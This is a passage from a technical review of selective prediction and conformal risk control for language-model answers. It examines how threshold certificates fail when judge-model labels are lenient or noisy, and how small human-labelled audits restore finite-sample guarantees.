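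A threshold can therefore pass with 19 accepted answers and no errors, or with 59 and two errors. Under the exact binomial bound, a threshold with 59 accepted answers passes only if it has no errors. With two errors, the bound is about 10%, twice the target. Like COIN, A-CRC-QA also requires all stricter thresholds to pass, so it can accept answers only if the list of candidates leaves out the strictest thresholds, which accept too few answers to pass.

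A-CRC-QA is less demanding because its guarantee is asymptotic. It controls the risk in the limit as the calibration set grows, but guarantees nothing for a set of any particular size. Conformal risk control, the method it adapts, has a guarantee for finite calibration sets, but only on average over many such sets, and only if tightening the threshold never raises an answer's loss. Here, rejecting a correct answer raises its loss from −α to 0, so that guarantee doesn't apply.

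This difference matters to an operator with one calibration set. The margin in A-CRC-QA shrinks as 1/n, where n is the size of the calibration set, but chance variation shrinks only as 1/√n. With a large calibration set, the true risk can therefore end up slightly above the target close to half the time. That may be acceptable for a search assistant whose operator recalibrates it every week, since the errors average out, but it is a poor fit for a medical system calibrated only once.

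Lin and Dong report that A-CRC-QA accepted 6.1 percentage points more answers than a Hoeffding bound on CoQA and 7.4 points more on MedMCQA. The exact binomial bound would have been a stronger baseline, and it might have narrowed the gap while keeping a finite-sample guarantee.

### How much any system must withhold

Even a perfect confidence score can't avoid abstaining if the model makes too many errors. If 30 of 100 answers are wrong and the target is 5%, the best possible system accepts all 70 correct answers and as many wrong ones as the target allows. That is 3.7 wrong answers, since 3.7/73.7 is 5%. It withholds the other 26.3. With μ for the share of all answers that are wrong, Kotte gives the general formula:

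share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α) = (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 26%

Only a more accurate model or a looser target can reduce this minimum, whatever the score, bound or amount of calibration data. An operator can compute the minimum from a few hundred labelled answers before building anything else.

Kotte measured μ for five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On average, 44% of their answers to TriviaQA questions were wrong, so reducing the error rate to 10% among the answers given requires withholding at least 38% of all answers. On open questions from Natural Questions, 80% were wrong, which raises the minimum to 78%. These labels came from exact match, which rejects many correct answers, so the real minimums are probably lower.

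Real systems withhold more than the minimum. The model in the 1,000-answer example also gets 30% wrong, but a threshold of 0.70 withholds 55% of its answers, compared with the minimum of 26%. About half of the difference comes from the need to be confident about the true risk, because a threshold of 0.60 has a measured risk of 4.5% and withholds only 40%. The rest arises because the score ranks some wrong answers above correct ones.

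### PriceCheck, with mathematics answers

Labels are nearly perfect for mathematics problems with a single final answer, since a program can compare the answer with the stored one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used such problems to test PriceCheck, which replaces the confidence score with repeated checks. The main check is to solve the problem again from scratch and compare the new answer with the proposed one. In another check, one model writes reasoning that leads to the proposed answer, and a second model tries to recover an answer from that reasoning.

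Checks can be compared by how much computation they take and by two rates measured on 100 labelled answers, the shares of correct and wrong answers that they pass. On the full set of answers, a new solution from a model with eight billion parameters agreed with 80% of the correct answers and 9% of the wrong ones. The answering model's P(True), at its best threshold, passed 73% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones.

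PriceCheck combines checks into rules. One rule has the model solve the problem repeatedly, accepting the proposed answer once three solutions agree with it and abstaining once three disagree. If the solutions were independent, this rule would accept 94% of the correct answers and only 0.6% of the wrong ones. But a model that has made a mistake once is likely to repeat it, so the predictions of risk were less reliable than those of coverage. PriceCheck therefore uses these predictions only to choose promising rules, and tests 23 of them on calibration data with the exact binomial test at δ/23.

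The test data were 2,326 answers to 500 competition problems, written by five versions of one model. Of these answers, 99 (4.3%) were wrong. At a target error rate of 1.5%, PriceCheck found a passing rule in all 15 splits of the data. These rules accepted 76.1% of the answers on average, and the error rate on the held-out answers never exceeded the target. With the same kind of test, a judge model accepted 71.9%, and a model trained to score each step of a solution accepted 66.6%. No rule based on the answering model's own confidence passed the test.

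The correction made a difference at the strictest target, 0.5%. Without it, a rule passed in every split, but the error rate on held-out answers exceeded the target in some of them. The correction reduced the share of splits where a rule passed to a third, and the held-out error rate did not exceed the target in any of those.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers designed the 23 rules using the same pool of answers. When they repeated the design 20 times, using separate problems each time, a rule passed the 1.5% target in only 10. They also chose 1.5% as their main target because it was the strictest at which half of those attempts succeeded.

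A bigger issue is that most problems appear about five times, once for each version of the model. Several versions tend to get the same hard problem wrong, and the errors had a correlation of 0.45 within problems. By a standard formula from survey sampling, 2,326 answers with this correlation carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. The binomial test assumes all 2,326 are independent, which makes its bounds too low.

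Lee and colleagues therefore also computed bounds that count each accepted problem once. These bounds were wider for every method, but PriceCheck kept its advantage over the model that scores solution steps. In simulations with correlations of 0.45 or higher, a test based on problem counts passed unsafe rules at most 3.6% of the time, within the intended limit of 5%.

Using one answer per problem is simpler, and Balaji does this throughout, but it leaves much less data. At a 1.5% error target with a Bonferroni correction for 23 rules, a rule needs 406 accepted answers without an error to pass. Holding out half of the 500 problems leaves only about 250 for calibration, so no rule could pass. Fixed-sequence testing lowers the requirement to 199, and it certified some rules where the Bonferroni correction certified none.

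### Future questions must come from the same source

All these guarantees assume that the calibration questions are independent draws from the same source as the questions the system will later receive. The answering model, its prompt and the method of computing the confidence score must also stay the same. A random sample of real users' questions meets the first condition better than a public benchmark, at least until users start asking about something new.

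To test what happens when the source of the questions changes, Balaji applied the GSM8K thresholds unchanged to six other question sets, including science exams and logic puzzles. This gave 72 combinations of model, task and score. The model's overall error rate on the new task was above the target in 45 of these, and the risk among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of those 45. It never exceeded the target in the other 27. The median risk among accepted answers was 94% of the overall error rate, so the scores had lost almost all of their value on the new tasks. Kotte similarly found that risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets.

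Changing how the system picks its answers can have the same effect. Balaji calibrated thresholds on single answers, then had two models write 32 answers to each problem and keep the one with the highest confidence score. This favours wrong answers that score well. In three of the four cases where thresholds passed often enough to measure, the risk among accepted answers rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the target. Calibrating on answers picked in the same way restores the guarantee, but average coverage then fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four main cases.

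## What wrong labels do to the guarantee

The guarantee attached to a threshold assumes that every correctness label is right. If the grader makes mistakes, the procedure limits only the measured risk. Users of a system certified at 5% may see more or fewer wrong answers than that, and the procedure may also fail to certify a system that never errs. The result depends on how often the grader is wrong about accepted answers, and in which direction.

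### Three graders and a 5% limit

The formula that links measured risk to true risk in an audit also holds for accepted answers alone. With p for the false pass rate and f for the false fail rate among accepted answers, it becomes

measured risk = f + true risk × (1 − p − f)

Suppose calibration has shown that the measured risk is at most 5%. The true risk can then be as high as

(0.05 − f) / (1 − p − f)

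Three graders that all pass 30% of the wrong answers give very different results:

| False pass rate | False fail rate | Highest true risk at a measured 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 7.1% |
| 30% | 2% | 4.4% |
| 30% | 6% | nothing can pass |

The first grader catches only 70% of the errors, so a measured risk of 5% can mean a true risk of 7.1%. The second also fails 2% of the correct answers. These false fails account for almost two of the five measured percentage points, so the true risk is back under the limit. The third fails 6% of the correct answers, so the measured risk cannot fall below 6% even if every answer is right, and no threshold can meet the limit.

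Even a floor below the limit can greatly increase the number of accepted answers the test needs. If a system never errs but the grader marks 4% of its answers wrong, the measured risk is 4%. The exact binomial test then needs about 1,300 accepted answers to have an even chance of showing that the measured risk is below 5%, whereas 59 would be enough with correct labels.

False fail rates above 5% are common. When prompted to grade factual correctness, the three strongest judges that Valjakka and colleagues tested failed 11–15% of the correct answers. If these judges failed the same share of the correct answers that a system accepted, no system could meet a 5% limit using the judges' labels. The rate may well be lower among confident answers, but an operator has to measure it on those answers.

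### When the errors are on the safe side

False fails add to the measured risk and false passes subtract from it, so

measured risk − true risk = (number of false fails − number of false passes) / accepted answers

If the accepted answers include at least as many false fails as false passes, the measured risk is at least as high as the true risk. In that case, a valid limit on measured risk is also a valid limit on true risk.

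This condition concerns numbers, not rates. At a true risk of 5%, there are 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so a false fail rate of 1% offsets a false pass rate of 19%. For a target risk α, the condition is

f ≥ p × α / (1 − α)

As long as p + f is below 1, the measured risk rises with the true risk, so this condition needs checking only at a true risk of exactly α. If it holds there, any threshold with a true risk above α also has a measured risk above α, and the procedure will certify such a threshold only with the small probability δ that the operator has already accepted. If the two rates change with the threshold, the condition has to hold at every unsafe threshold the procedure might choose.

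If a grader passes 30% of the wrong accepted answers, the guarantee holds only if the false fail rate is at least 0.3% at a 1% target, 1.6% at a 5% target and 7.5% at a 20% target. The false fail rate also has to stay below the target, or even a system with no wrong answers would fail. At a 5% target, it therefore has to be between 1.6% and 5%. Within that range, a higher false fail rate lowers coverage. At a false fail rate of 3%, for example, the system can pass only if its true risk is below 3.0%, which usually means rejecting many more answers.

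An operator who knew both rates could adjust the limit on measured risk to compensate, as *Noisy but Valid* does, but estimating the rates requires human labels.

### Random flips make the procedure cautious

Suppose that each label has the same chance ε of being flipped, whether the answer is correct or wrong. Among accepted answers, most flips then hit correct ones, simply because there are more of them. Take 1,000 accepted answers, 50 of them wrong, with 5% of the labels flipped. On average, 47.5 correct answers become "wrong" and 2.5 wrong answers become "correct", which raises the measured risk from 5% to 9.5%. The procedure responds with a stricter threshold. With p and f both equal to ε, the highest true risk that can meet the limit is

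(α − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) ran this experiment on a related task, in which a judge model picks the better of two chatbot replies. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and SCOPE accepts its verdict only if the averaged preference is strong enough. A verdict is correct if it matches a person's choice. They tested four judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of 2,000 pairs. They swapped the person's choice in up to 20% of the calibration pairs, left the test pairs unchanged, and repeated the calibration on 500 random splits.

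With a 10% target, the averages over the 12 combinations of judge and dataset were:

| Flipped labels | Highest true risk by the formula | True risk in the test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.9% | 60% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 38% |
| 10% | 0% | 1.0% | 9% |
| 15% | nothing can pass | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 20% | nothing can pass | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The formula predicts these results closely. SCOPE defines risk as the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, so the floor applies. Flipping 10% of the labels raises the floor to the limit.

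The little coverage left at higher flip rates comes from luck. At a 10% target, ten accepted calibration verdicts with no apparent error can satisfy SCOPE's rule. Even when 15% of the labels are flipped, there is about a 20% chance that ten correct verdicts in a row have no flipped labels. The low risks in the last rows are also weak evidence about the accepted verdicts, because splits in which SCOPE accepted nothing evidently count as zero risk.

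Badshah and colleagues call the loss of coverage "the desirable failure mode", since the system abstains more instead of violating its guarantee. That is reasonable for random errors, but flipping 5% of the labels removed more than a third of the coverage.

### A risk averaged over all outputs

Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, found the same caution in a system that describes images. Their method splits each description into separate claims and asks the model whether each claim is true of the image. It then deletes the claims for which the probability of "Yes" is below a threshold. The system abstains on an image if no claims are left. They calibrated LLaVA-1.5, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 400 photographs and tested it on 100 more, averaging over 20 random sets of flips:

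| Flipped labels | Threshold | Risk in the test | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.1% | 68% |
| 15% | 0.964 | below 0.1% | 77% |

Each threshold had to meet a 10% limit. By the formula for accepted answers, nothing should pass when 15% of the labels are wrong, but the system still described 23% of the images.

The reason is that IntroConformal defines risk differently. For each image, it calculates the share of remaining claims that are false, and it averages these shares over all images, counting an image with no claims left as zero. If every remaining claim were true, flipping 15% of the labels would give a measured risk of 15% on the 23% of images that still have a description, but only 3.4% over all images. The method subtracts a margin of 5.4 points from the 10% limit to allow for chance. The threshold can still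 pass because 3.4% is below the remaining 4.6%. The floor does not apply because the system can always lower its average risk by abstaining more.

Counting empty descriptions as free of error also weakens the promise to users. If the system abstains on 77% of images, it could meet a 10% average error even with about 44% of the claims false in a typical remaining description. Even without flipped labels, the 5.4% average error corresponds to 7.2% among the images that kept a description. Atabuzzaman and colleagues guarantee an average error of at most 17% after correcting for a search over many thresholds, and they interpret this as meaning that at least 83% of the remaining claims are true on average. That doesn't follow, because their average includes the empty descriptions. An operator should therefore check what the risk is divided by before comparing guarantees.

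Their tests on other images also show how common real labelling errors can be. GPT-5.4 labelled the claims about photographs of birds, cars and dogs, and about scanned invoices. A person who checked 372 of these claims disagreed with it on 14%, close to the highest flip rate in the experiment. But there is no evidence that GPT-5.4's errors were random, and the paper acknowledges that a systematic bias in the labels could make the threshold too permissive.

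### Why earlier theory was optimistic

The idea that noisy labels are mostly harmless comes from work on conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, tested the idea on small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's labels, which differed from the majority's on about 5% of the images. The sets were meant to contain the majority label 90% of the time and did so about 93% of the time. The classifier usually gives a wrong label a low probability, so the procedure enlarges the sets to include it.

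In simulations with ten classes, whether this held depended on the kind of error. Replacing 5% of the labels at random again made the sets larger than necessary, and with an ideal classifier they contained the right label about 94% of the time. But when the errors changed the rarest labels to the most frequent one, the rate fell below 90%. The researchers note that such errors are "not uncommon in medical applications", where an annotator may mistake a rare abnormal case for a normal one.

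A lenient judge makes the same kind of error. Among accepted answers, "wrong" is a rarer label than "correct", and a lenient judge changes some "wrong" labels to "correct". Einbinder and colleagues also proved that for any noise that changes the distribution of labels, there is some confidence score for which the sets contain the right label less often than they would with clean labels. They still concluded that correcting for label noise is unnecessary except in "pathological" cases. That is too optimistic for judge models, because leniency is common among them.

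The first version of the paper left open whether the result extends to procedures that limit a risk. A later version, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise* (Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues, 2022), extends it to them under certain conditions. In one experiment, the researchers used 105 images with imperfect labels from individual annotators to calibrate a system that lists the objects in a photograph. The share of objects the system missed stayed within the limit.

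One of their results, for data that arrive one item at a time, requires only that the expected loss be at least as high under the noisy labels as under the true ones. In selective prediction, if the loss counts accepted wrong answers, this means there must be at least as many false fails as false passes. The published version, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), claims safety only for noise that "is dispersive and increases variability".

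Random mistakes in the reference answers are usually safe as well. If a dataset stores a random wrong answer to a free-text question, the grader fails every correct answer, but a wrong answer is unlikely to match the stored one. This produces false fails with almost no false passes. Mistakes in the reference answers are dangerous when the answering model makes them too, because the grader then passes wrong answers.

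### When the judge shares the model's misconceptions

Judges often err mainly in one direction. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of how well models remember facts about a user, people sorted the errors of two judges. DeepSeek-R1 had marked 21 wrong answers correct and only one correct answer wrong. POLLUX was stricter and often marked correct answers as incomplete. A procedure that is safe with one judge may therefore be unsafe with another, even on the same answers.

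Take again a judge that passes ten of a model's 100 wrong answers, all ten of them very confident mistakes that the judge shares with the model. Suppose the model answered 400 questions and the judge makes no false fails:

| Accepted answers | Wrong | Wrong but passed | False pass rate | Measured risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (all) | 100 | 10 | 10% | 22.5% | 25% |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
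| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 10% |

When the threshold accepts 200 answers, a measured error rate of 5% corresponds to a true error rate of 10%. An operator who corrected the measured rate using the overall false pass rate of 10% would estimate a true error rate of only 0.05/0.90, or 5.6%.

A stricter threshold does not help here. Going from 200 accepted answers to 100 removes the ten errors that the judge can detect but keeps the ten that it can't, so the measured risk falls to zero while the true risk stays at 10%. If the operator's target were 1%, the procedure would tighten the threshold in this way and, with enough similar data, certify the result.

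Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would match 33% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A stronger judge from another company may therefore still share many of the answering model's mistakes.

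Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake, and marked a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. On balance, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Operators usually choose a judge stronger than the answering model, so the risk they measure without reference answers is likely to be too low.

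The size of the effect depends on how often the judge is also wrong on the questions that the model gets wrong. If the judge is wrong on half of those questions, and the two then agree on the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the judge passes 30% of the model's wrong answers. The 60% may not apply to free text, where far more wrong answers are possible, or to judges that see a reference answer. Kim and colleagues also did not examine confident answers separately.

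Judges can also share a tendency to grade too strictly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Both tended to grade below the human raters. In selective prediction, this shared strictness would reduce coverage without harming users.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* suggests that vocabulary or writing style may also affect both a judge's verdict and a model's stated confidence. If a model writes its false answers in an assured style and the judge is more likely to pass answers in that style, the false passes will concentrate among the accepted answers, even if the judge has no wrong information about the subject.

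### What a COIN certificate promises

COIN shows how far the wording of a guarantee can be from what the labels support. Wang and colleagues define the risk as the probability that an accepted answer fails to match the ground truth. In their main TriviaQA experiments, an answer matches if a neural network rates its similarity to the reference above 0.7. Leaving aside the correction for searching many thresholds, a certificate with a 10% target and a δ of 5% therefore says:

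> With 95% probability over the choice of calibration set, at most 10% of accepted answers will have a similarity score of 0.7 or less.

This certificate applies to similarity scores, so a wrong name that the network rates as similar to the right one counts as a success, and a correct answer in unusual words can count as an error. Without human labels for the accepted answers, we can't tell whether the true risk is above or below 10%.

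Wang and colleagues scored the test answers by the same rule. They also repeated the TriviaQA test with a different label, which required the answer and the reference to entail each other. For 218 questions about images, they used labels from Qwen2.5-3B, a small judge model. The average error rate stayed below the target with all three labels. They present this as evidence that the method works with different measures of correctness.

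COIN's guarantee holds only in the sense that the method can limit how often any given label occurs. The binomial calculation requires a fixed labelling rule and independent questions, and it would work equally well if "correct" meant that the answer contained the letter E. The three results therefore support COIN's statistics, but they don't show that any of the three labels agrees with a careful reader's judgment.

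COIN's default uncertainty score for free text, semantic entropy, usually relies on an entailment classifier, as the entailment label does. One mistake by the classifier can therefore affect both the score and the label.

### Why a test with the same grader finds nothing wrong

Operators usually check a threshold on held-out answers. If the same grader labels them, this check can find bad luck in the calibration set or a programming error, but not a biased grader. The following three systems would produce the same share of "wrong" labels among accepted answers:

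| Grader | True risk | False pass rate | False fail rate | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Lenient | 10% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Strict | 0% | none to pass | 5% | 5% |

The operator sees only confidence scores and labels. If these have the same distribution in all three cases, the operator cannot tell the cases apart, no matter how many test answers or random splits they use. For instance, the 100 splits in COIN's experiments show how much the measured risk varies by chance, but any bias in the similarity label affects all of them.

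A larger calibration set makes a wrong certificate more likely. Suppose a threshold has a true risk of 8%, and the grader passes half of the accepted wrong answers and makes no false fails. The measured risk is 4%. With a 5% target and a δ of 5%, the exact binomial test passes this unsafe threshold with the following probabilities:

| Accepted calibration answers | Apparent errors allowed | With correct labels | With the lenient grader |
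|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 336 | 10 | below 0.1% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 38 | below 0.1% | 41% |
| 5,000 | 224 | below 0.1% | 96% |

When the labels are correct, more calibration data makes the test better at rejecting the threshold. The lenient grader's labels make the test estimate the wrong quantity, and more data only makes that estimate more precise. As the calibration set grows, the failure probability therefore rises from 9% to 96%, although the operator set it at 5%. A small calibration set gives some protection only because its bound is so wide.

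Testing with a different judge is better, since a disagreement shows that at least one of the two is wrong. But agreement is weak evidence that both are right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges gave about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against known correct answers, separately for each answering model.

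## Restoring the guarantee with a small set of human labels

If people check a random sample of the accepted answers, the operator can again guarantee a limit on true risk. The simplest procedure uses only the human labels. Three others add thousands of labels from a judge and use the human labels to account for its mistakes. With many judges, this adjustment loses so much precision that the guarantee is weaker than it would be with the human labels alone.

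In this fictitious example, an operator has fixed a threshold and wants to show that the true risk is at most 5%, with a δ of 5%. People check 400 randomly chosen accepted answers and find 10 wrong. A judge grades the same 400 and another 5,000 accepted answers that nobody checks. The operator has two judges to choose from:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 10 | 8 | 9 |
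| Correct answers failed, out of 390 | 10 | 2 |
| False pass rate | 20% | 10% |
| False fail rate | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Measured risk in the audit | 4.5% | 2.75% |

### Human labels alone

With 10 errors in 400 answers, the exact binomial upper bound on the true risk is 4.2%, so the threshold passes. It would also pass with 12 errors (3.0%), but not with 13. A system with a true risk of 2.5% passes this test 79% of the time, and one with a true risk of 4% passes 19% of the time.

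The guarantee holds however bad the judge is, because the test doesn't use the judge. Before the test, the operator can still use the judge's labels on other answers to choose a confidence score and the threshold to test. A bad choice lowers coverage or makes the test fail, but it does not raise the chance of certifying an unsafe threshold.

### Adjusting the limit for the judge's error rates

*Noisy but Valid* keeps the judge's labels as they are and changes the limit that they have to meet. With p for the false pass rate and f for the false fail rate, a system whose true risk is exactly α has a measured risk of

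α′ = f + (1 − p − f) × α

If the operator knew p and f exactly, showing that the measured risk is below α′ would be the same as showing that the true risk is below α. In practice, p and f are estimates from the audit, so the pass mark has to be lower than α′:

pass mark = α′ − z × √[ α′(1 − α′)/N + α² p(1 − p)/(wrong answers audited) + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/(correct answers audited) ]

N is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and z is 1.645 for a δ of 5%. The first term under the root is the chance variation in the judged answers. The second and third are the uncertainty in the false pass rate and the false fail rate. For the two judges, the formula gives:

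| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted limit α′ | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Pass mark for the measured risk | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| True risk at the pass mark | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| The same, if the operator knew p and f exactly | 4.3% | 4.4% |

With Judge A, the system passes only if its true risk is near 2.8% or lower. Human labels alone allow an observed risk of 3.0%, so the 5,000 extra labels provide no benefit. Judge B raises the limit to 3.8%, which could let the operator use a looser threshold.

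The last row shows how much of the loss comes from estimating the error rates. *Noisy but Valid* calls this loss the "Oracle Gap" and proves that, with many judged answers, a test with estimated rates always has less power than one with known rates. For Judge A, the audit accounts for 89% of the variance, so having the judge grade an unlimited number of answers would raise the 2.8% only to 2.9%. More human labels would narrow the gap, as would reliable bounds on the error rates from another source.

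Both kinds of judge error lower Judge A's figure, which is 2.8%. It would rise to 3.2% if the judge caught one more wrong answer, or to 3.4% if it rejected two correct answers instead of ten.

The paper also derives a condition for when the judge makes the test more powerful than human labels alone. If R is the true risk and the number of judged answers is large, the condition is

(1 − p − f)² > [ α² p(1 − p)/R + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

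At a true risk of 2.5%, the left side is 0.60 for Judge A and the right side is 1.61, so the judge does not help. For Judge B, the values are 0.80 and 0.56, so it does. Whether a judge helps also depends on the target. With a limit of 25% and a true risk of 20%, the right side for Judge A falls to 0.42, so Judge A helps.

The experiments in *Noisy but Valid* are closer to the easier case. The main simulation has a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. The other experiments certify classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech, and the safety of a chatbot. The adjusted test did better than human labels alone when the judge was accurate, and worse when the judge was inaccurate. The judge was also more accurate with several prompts combined than with either of two single prompts.

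### Applying the adjusted test to accepted answers

*Noisy but Valid* tests the failure rate over all of a model's outputs. In selective prediction, every quantity in its formula must be estimated from accepted answers only. For example, a judge may pass 30% of all wrong answers but 50% of the confident ones that get accepted. Using the 30% rate would then set the limit on judged failures too high.

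Each threshold also needs its own test, because the two error rates can change as the threshold moves. The operator can test the thresholds in a fixed order, as with correct labels, and stop at the first failure. For each threshold, the operator recalculates p, f and the pass mark from the audited answers that the threshold accepts.

A good confidence score leaves few wrong answers from which to estimate p, and the formula is weakest here because it treats the estimates as normally distributed, a poor approximation with only ten wrong answers. Suppose a judge catches 80% of errors and never marks a correct answer wrong. It has an 11% chance of catching all ten errors in the audit. Both estimated error rates are then zero, so the two audit terms vanish and the formula treats the judge as perfect. The pass mark becomes 4.5%, which this judge's labels would meet even if the true risk were 5.6%.

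In its abstract, *Noisy but Valid* claims "finite-sample Type-I error control", meaning a limit on the chance of certifying an unsafe system. Its theorem is weaker because it allows that chance to exceed the limit δ by an amount that shrinks only as the inverse square root of the numbers of judged answers, audited correct answers and audited wrong answers. The paper acknowledges that the approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggests exact binomial bounds as a future improvement.

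Exact bounds would make the test in the example much harder to pass. If the operator divides δ equally among the three sources of uncertainty, the lower bound on Judge B's catch rate, based on nine catches out of ten errors, is 53%. The system then passes only if its true risk is near 1.9%, compared with 3.8% under the normal approximation. Most of Judge B's apparent advantage therefore depends on trusting a catch rate estimated from ten wrong answers.

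### Bounding false passes and false fails separately

Lee, Kim and colleagues, whose definition of correctness requires the answer to entail the reference, also propose a way to combine human and machine labels. It starts from the identity that links true risk to measured risk:

true risk = measured risk + joint share of false passes − joint share of false fails

The joint shares are fractions of all accepted answers, so they differ from the false pass and false fail rates. For Judge A, the audit gives 18/400 + 2/400 − 10/400 = 10/400, or 2.5%.

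The procedure bounds each term of the identity separately:

1. The grader is an entailment classifier with an adjustable cut-off. Using the human labels, the procedure sets the cut-off so that a binomial upper bound on the joint share of false passes is at most a chosen value, ε.
2. It computes a binomial lower bound on the joint share of false fails, also from the human labels.
3. It computes a binomial upper bound on the measured risk, from the many answers that only the classifier has graded.
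4. It adds the first and third bounds and subtracts the second.

The adjustable cut-off is useful because a stricter one produces fewer false passes and more false fails, and the second bound subtracts the false fails. Lee and colleagues try five values of ε and keep the one that makes this bound lowest, dividing δ among the five to account for the choice. They then average the result with the bound from human labels alone, weighting each by its share of the accepted answers.

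One way to choose the confidence threshold is by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates, with the allowed failure probability δ divided by the number of steps. Dividing by the number of steps is enough if tightening the threshold never raises the true risk. If it can, the divisor is too small, because the results of earlier steps determine which thresholds the search tests. Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids this problem.

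### Results on Natural Questions

Lee and colleagues tested the procedure on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and Alpaca-7B, two models that are now obsolete. People labelled 4,595 of GPT-3.5's answers and 7,374 of Alpaca's. The researchers used 80% of these for calibration and the rest for testing. They set the limit on true risk at 25%, with a δ of 2%. The combined procedure used three quarters of the human calibration labels and 10,000 answers labelled only by the classifier.

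For GPT-3.5, the combined procedure accepted 73.3% of the answers, at a risk of 15.9% on the test set. The human-only procedure with all the labels accepted 75.4%, which makes it look as if the classifier replaced a quarter of the human work at little cost. But the 75.4% is an average over two confidence scores, one of which was much better than the other:

| Labels | Coverage with sequence probability | Coverage with agreement among repeated answers |
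|---|---|---|
| All human labels | 64.7% | 86.0% |
| Three quarters of the human labels, plus the classifier | 28.3%, limit not met | 77.7% |
| Exact match | 55.0%, limit not met | 53.3%, limit not met |

With the better score, the human-only procedure accepted 8.3 percentage points more than the combined one. Its extra human labels explain little of this difference, because by the binomial calculation, using a quarter fewer human labels would widen the margin for chance only from about 2.2 to 2.5 points. Human labels alone would therefore probably have done better even with the smaller set, but Lee and colleagues do not report that comparison. For Alpaca, the combined procedure accepted 31.7%, while human labels alone accepted 29.6% on average and about 41% with the better score.

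The combined procedure did have the advantage of choosing automatically whether to use either score alone or both together. On SQuAD questions with a 15% limit, human labels alone gave 89.6% coverage with sequence probability, the better score, but only 31.9% with the other. The automatic choice gave 85.0%. This would help an operator who didn't know which score to use, but they could get the same benefit from human labels alone by testing both scores and dividing δ between them.

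In 100 random splits of GPT-3.5's answers, with sequence probability as the score, grading by exact match never gave a threshold whose bound was at or below the 25% limit. The coverage figures in the exact-match row are therefore for the threshold with the lowest bound. By human judgement, the risk at those thresholds was only 9% and 13%, which is under the limit, but exact match marked so many correct answers wrong that the bounds stayed above 25%.

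Lee and colleagues also tried two versions that treated the classifier's labels as correct. These versions' risk on GPT-3.5's answers stayed between 3% and 20%, also below the limit. The experiment therefore shows that the correction reduces coverage, but not that the guarantee would have failed without it, though it could have failed with a more lenient grader.

### Correcting the judge's average error

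Prediction-powered inference is PPI++ with the weight λ fixed at 1. It corrects the risk measured on the judged answers by the judge's average error in the audit, so it doesn't require separate error rates. Suppose Judge A marks 4.5% of the 5,000 answers wrong, and in the audit it marks 4.5% wrong while humans mark 2.5% wrong. The estimate is then 4.5% + (2.5% − 4.5%) = 2.5%. The estimate is right on average whatever the judge's accuracy, as long as the audited and judged answers are random samples of the same accepted answers.

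A bad judge makes the estimate less precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the variance in terms of the judge's error rates. In simpler notation, let m be the measured risk, d the share of answers on which judge and people disagree, and b the difference between the measured and true risk. With n audited answers and N judged ones,

variance = m(1 − m)/N + (d − b²)/n

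A risk estimate based on n human labels alone has a variance of R(1 − R)/n. At low risk, adding the judge therefore helps only if it disagrees with people less often than the system gives a wrong answer. Judge A disagrees with people on 12 of the 400 answers, while only 10 answers are wrong, so using it with the 400 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 300 human labels alone would. Judge B disagrees on only three answers, and using it gives about the same precision as 1,000 human labels alone.

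This standard is hard to meet when the true risk is low. If a system is wrong on 2.5% of its accepted answers, the judge must agree with people on more than 97.5% of them. In the 300-output audit by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the best of five judges agreed with people on 95.3%, although that sample included low-confidence answers, which may be harder to grade.

Giving the judge less weight helps. With the best λ, the 400 labels are as informative as about 580 labels for Judge A (λ of about 0.4) and 1,230 for Judge B (λ of about 0.75). But an operator who wants a finite-sample guarantee has to choose λ using separate labelled data, which leaves fewer labels for the test.

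Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the corrected estimate to set thresholds. They test the thresholds in a fixed order, using an upper bound on the risk at each one. The bound can take three forms.

The first uses the normal approximation. It is the tightest, but its guarantee is only approximate.

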